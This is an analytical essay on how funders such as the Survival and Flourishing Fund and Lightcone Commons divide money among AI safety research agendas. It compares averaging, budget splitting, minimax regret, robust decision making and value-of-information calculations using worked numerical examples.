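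For 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to distribute $20 million to $40 million, including separate rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human enhancement. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), a four-time recommender, reports that the core of the process has hardly changed since 2021 but is under strain. Recommenders faced more than 200 applications and were supposed to spend about 30 hours, which is nine minutes per application with no time for meetings. He has consistently spent more than that, sometimes several times as much, and still felt short of time. In *SFF is very suboptimal*, another 2026 recommender calls the process slow and unpleasant for everyone involved, but guesses that its grants achieve more than half of what a better system would achieve with the same money. Both accounts are insiders' impressions, and neither recommender measured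 what the grants did.

Lightcone Commons, a platform that opened in July 2026, offers a version of the S-process to many funders at once. The Long-Term Future Fund and the ARM Fund each expected to put about $2 million into its first round, and Lightcone Commons had decided the round's grants by November. Evaluators may ignore applications outside their expertise, which should ease the nine-minute problem. They also earn 2% of the money that funders direct through them. This rewards them for persuading funders, who will often have to wait years to find out whether the evaluators were right.

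When two funders like the same project, each would prefer the other to pay for it, so Lightcone Commons makes them split the cost in proportion to their budgets. Suppose a funder with $2 million wants a project to have up to $100,000 and a funder with $1 million wants it to have up to $150,000. The larger funder pays about $67,000 of the first $100,000 and the smaller pays about $33,000. The smaller funder then pays the remaining $50,000 alone.

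### Three ways to divide $3 million

How much these procedures differ is easiest to see with small numbers. Two recommenders value successive millions for two invented agendas:

| | First million | Second million | Third million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recommender 1, agenda A | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| Recommender 1, agenda B | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Recommender 2, agenda A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Recommender 2, agenda B | 9 | 5 | 2 |
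| Average, agenda A | 5.5 | 3 | 1 |
| Average, agenda B | 6.5 | 4 | 1.5 |

The funder has $3 million. Going by the averages, the best three uses are B's first million (6.5), A's first million (5.5) and B's second million (4). If each recommender controls half the budget, recommender 1 spends $1.5 million on A and recommender 2 spends $1.5 million on B. A funder who backs only the agenda with the higher average gives B all $3 million.

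| Rule | A gets | B gets | Value according to recommender 1 | Value according to recommender 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average the values | $1 million | $2 million | 17 | 15 |
| Half the budget each | $1.5 million | $1.5 million | 18.5 | 12.5 |
| Everything to the top agenda | $0 | $3 million | 8 | 16 |

Backing only the top agenda is the worst of the three options if the chance that recommender 2 is right is 75% or less, and it is the best only if that chance is above 90%. It gives up A's first million, which recommender 1 values at 10, to fund B's third million, which even recommender 2 values at only 2.

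Averaging produces the highest combined value because that is what it maximises. But it relies on both recommenders meaning the same thing by a point. If recommender 1 doubled every number, averaging would give A two million and B one. The half-budget rule would still give the same result, because it uses only each recommender's own comparisons. This is an advantage when experts use personal scales or are tempted to exaggerate.

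### Consensus or champions

The S-process deliberately favours individual enthusiasm, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund explains that it generally prefers grants that at least one recommender is excited about to grants that excite everyone. The best-known argument for this approach is *Hits-based Giving* (2016), an essay Holden Karnofsky wrote while running the foundation Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky compared philanthropy to venture capital, where a few enormous successes pay for many failures. One of his examples was Katharine McCormick's funding of the research behind the contraceptive pill. He argued that a funder looking for hits should not insist on strong evidence, a high chance of success or the agreement of experts, because an opportunity with all of these probably already has funding.

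Ten safe grants worth 3 each add up to 30, while ten risky ones add up to 100 if nine fail and one is worth 100. Sempere's participants often put most of the value of nine past grants on a single one, so they evidently believed that AI safety grants follow the second pattern.

Averaging capped scores is a poor way to find hits. Suppose one manager at the Long-Term Future Fund thinks a proposal could be a hit and gives it a 5, while two colleagues give it a 1. Its average is 2.33, below the 2023 threshold of 2.9, but a proposal with three scores of 3 passes. The manager cannot show that the first proposal might be 50 times as valuable as the second. The cap is more to blame than the averaging. If the three could give values without a limit, 100, 1 and 1 would average 34 and beat 10, 10 and 10. A funder can therefore keep averaging and still find hits, provided that it trusts the large values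 people give.

Funders have good reason not to trust a project's champions fully. If twelve judges make independent, normally distributed errors with mean zero and the same standard deviation, the most optimistic estimate will on average be about 1.6 standard deviations above the truth. A champion's high rating is therefore likely to be partly error, and this error tends to grow with the size of the panel. The funder should ask what the champion knows that the other judges don't. Someone who has worked on the method for years may well see something that eleven generalists have missed, but a champion with the same evidence as everyone else is probably overestimating the project.

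Backing champions also makes most sense when the funder can stop a failing project early, as ARPA-E can.

### Work that most judges think harmful

An alignment grant can do damage, whereas a venture capitalist can lose only the money invested. The ARM Fund worries most about work that speeds up AI progress or makes dangerous AI look safe, and it tries to screen out grants with a high enough chance of serious harm. The Long-Term Future Fund says it will not fund projects it expects to be harmful on balance, no matter how much money it has.

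Individual budgets don't protect against grants that one recommender thinks are harmful. Suppose recommender 2 thinks the first million for agenda A would do great harm and values it at −20 instead of 1. The average for that million falls from 5.5 to −5, and averaging now gives B the whole $3 million. Under the half-budget rule, A still gets $1.5 million, because recommender 1 can spend half the budget without taking recommender 2's fears into account.

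Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. If any one of twelve people can fund a harmful project, and each has an independent 10% chance of mistaking it for a good one, the chance that somebody funds it is 72%. That chance rises as more people are added, even if they are careful and well-meaning.

Giving everyone a veto is no better. If each of the twelve has a 10% chance of mistaking a good project for a harmful one, 72% of the good projects will get at least one veto. Lightcone Commons has no vetoes, because it is meant to help funders with very different worldviews work together. A veto would also achieve little, since a determined funder could leave the platform and make the grant anyway.

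A funder can avoid most of both errors by using majority rule only for harm. The funder asks each judge separately whether the project would do more harm than good. A champion can then overrule colleagues who think the project useless, but not a majority who think it harmful. If each judge independently erred 10% of the time, at least seven of twelve would wrongly approve a harmful project less than once in 10,000 cases. Real judges share many of their errors, so the true figure would be much higher, but the rule would still be safer than letting any one of them decide.

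The 2025 S-process round shows why harm needs a separate question. At least two recommenders publicly disendorsed a recommendation of $667,000 for the company Ovelle Bio, yet $108,000 of it came from the averaged recommender, so averaging does not reliably filter out contested grants. A disendorsement alone also does not show whether the recommender considered the grant harmful or merely wasteful.

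### Minimax regret

So far the funder has treated the recommenders' numbers as estimates to combine. But the recommenders may disagree because they hold different threat models, and the funder may have no basis for judging how likely each one is to be right. Several methods are designed for decisions like this.

Minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, needs no odds. The regret of a choice is how much less it is worth than the best choice the funder could have made had it known the truth. The funder picks the choice whose largest possible regret is smallest. If recommender 1 is right, the best allocation of the $3 million gives $2 million to A and $1 million to B, and is worth 20. If recommender 2 is right, the best allocation gives everything to B and is worth 16.

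| A gets | B gets | Regret if recommender 1 is right | Regret if recommender 2 is right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $2 million | $1 million | 0 | 6 |
| $1.25 million | $1.75 million | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| $1 million | $2 million | 3 | 1 |
| $0 | $3 million | 12 | 0 |

The second row is the minimax regret choice. Many funders would find this kind of hedging natural, and it limits how badly they can go wrong.

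Its main weakness is that an option the funder rejects can still change the result. Suppose someone proposes agenda E, which needs the whole $3 million and would be worth 30 if recommender 1 is right and nothing otherwise. E's largest regret is 16, so the funder rejects it. But E raises the best achievable value in recommender 1's world from 20 to 30. The funder now minimizes the maximum regret, at 10, by giving A $2 million and B $1 million, which moves $750,000 from B to A. This is similar to the earlier example, where adding an agenda changed the scales and reversed a ranking.

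The method also produces the same result whether the funder thinks recommender 1 has a 50% or a 1% chance of being right. That is reasonable if the funder knows nothing about the odds, but wasteful if the funder knows a little.

### Robust decision making

Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND set out robust decision making in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Most analyses start by agreeing on what is likely and then find the best plan. Robust decision making starts with a plan and searches for the conditions under which it would fail:

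1. The analysts and the decision-maker choose some candidate plans and a standard for an acceptable result.
2. A computer model runs each plan through many possible futures, often thousands.
3. The analysts look for what the futures in which a plan fails have in common.
4. They change the plan to deal with those futures, and repeat.

Suppose a funder is choosing between AI control and a theoretical agenda. It isn't sure whether monitors that work on today's models will work on much stronger ones, whether developers will use them, or whether there will be ten years for research or only three. These three uncertainties give eight possible futures. Control succeeds if the monitors work and developers use them, which happens in two of the eight. Theory succeeds if there are ten years, which happens in four. If half of the money is enough for either agenda, splitting the money between them succeeds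 in five.

The three remaining failures all occur when there are only three years. In one of them, the monitors would work but developers don't use them. The funder could therefore spend part of the control money on engineers who build the monitors into a developer's systems, a grant it would not have identified from a ranking of agendas. If that gets the monitors used, the plan fails only when there are only three years and the monitors don't work on stronger models.

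The share of futures in which a plan fails is not its probability of failure. The improved plan fails in two of eight futures, but if the funder sees a 90% chance of having only three years and a 50% chance that the monitors will work, its chance of failure is 45%. Users of the method can reply that they bring in probabilities at the end, when they ask how likely the bad futures would have to be for another plan to be better. In the $3 million example, giving $1 million to A and $2 million to B has the highest expected value whenever the chance that recommender 1 is right is between 10% and 62.5%. Two people who put that chance at 20% and 60% can therefore still agree on the grant.

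A more serious objection to using robust decision making for alignment is that it needs a model of how grants lead to outcomes. Water planners, who use the method often, can simulate a reservoir, but nobody has a comparable model of alignment research. A plan may look robust only because the analysts didn't think of a future in which it fails.

### The value of information

A funder may also be able to pay for an answer before committing the rest of the money. The value of a test is the expected value of deciding after seeing its result, minus the expected value of deciding now:

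$$\text{VOI}=\sum_s P(s)\,\max_a E[V(a)\mid s]\;-\;\max_a E[V(a)],$$

where $s$ is a possible result of the test and $a$ a possible way to spend the money.

Suppose the funder gives each recommender a 50% chance of being right. The best way to divide the $3 million now has an expected value of 16. If the funder could first learn which recommender was right, the expected value would rise to 18, the average of two equally likely outcomes, 20 and 16. The funder would have to pay for the test out of the same $3 million, so the test is worth running only if it costs no more than about $670,000.

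Few tests are perfect. If the result points to the right recommender 80% of the time, the test is worth only about $180,000. A test that is right 60% of the time is worth nothing, because the funder would then believe recommender 1 with a probability of either 60% or 40%, and would give $1 million to A and $2 million to B in both cases. Even a well-designed and informative study has no value to a funder who would make the same grants whatever it found.

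When a champion defends a grant as a learning opportunity, it is useful to ask which result would change the funder's spending, and how. For example, if debate failed to reach the game's safe outcomes in practical training, a funder might move money to control research. If the funder would pay for a larger experiment whether the first succeeded or failed, it should not count the first experiment's information as a benefit.

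The obvious objection is that the calculation requires the odds that each recommender is right and the accuracy of the test, which are unavailable under deep uncertainty. Nobody knows how accurately an experiment on today's models predicts the behaviour of far stronger ones, and the difference between 60% and 80% accuracy determines whether the test has any value. The method also counts only the test's value to the funder. Published results can redirect a whole field's work, so a test with no value to one funder may still be worth paying for.

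### When a researcher should ignore the ranking

A researcher choosing an agenda usually has to commit several years to it, while a funder can spread its money across agendas. A funder's ranking is also based on what a typical team would do with the money, so it leaves out the facts about the researcher that matter most to the choice.

Personal fit can easily outweigh the differences between good agendas. Suppose a year of average work is worth 10 points on debate and 6 on interpretability. A mathematician who would be an average debate researcher but three times as productive as the average interpretability researcher would contribute 10 points a year on debate and 18 on interpretability, so they should choose interpretability. The Long-Term Future Fund considers the fit between applicant and project, including the applicant's enthusiasm, crucial to success. It advises people not to reshape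 their proposals to resemble its higher-ranked examples, because it doesn't expect this to improve their chances of a grant or the results.

People are bad at predicting their own fit, so a trial is often worthwhile. A small three-month project takes little time compared with a career, and it is a far more accurate test than most that a funder can buy. The trial should be in an agenda the researcher might switch to, because otherwise it won't help with the decision.

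Neglectedness can also justify a different choice, because an agenda may be short of people but not money, or the reverse. If an agenda's total value grows with the logarithm of the number of people working on it, the value of one more person is proportional to the agenda's importance divided by the number already working on it. An agenda three times as important as another but with ten times as many researchers gains less than a third as much from a newcomer. Irving's advice that many safety researchers should leave the AI companies rests on similar reasoning. A funder's ranking may mislead someone deciding what to work on, since an agenda can rank low for more money because it already has plenty and cannot find people to hire.

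But an agenda may be neglected for good reason. Reviewers agree much more about which work is weak than about how to rank the strong work, so a researcher can more safely depart from a ranking near its top than near its bottom. Someone drawn to an agenda that nearly all the raters marked down should first find out why, and be able to say what the raters missed. If they marked it down because they expect it to do harm, good personal fit doesn't answer that objection, because a talented researcher would do more harm.
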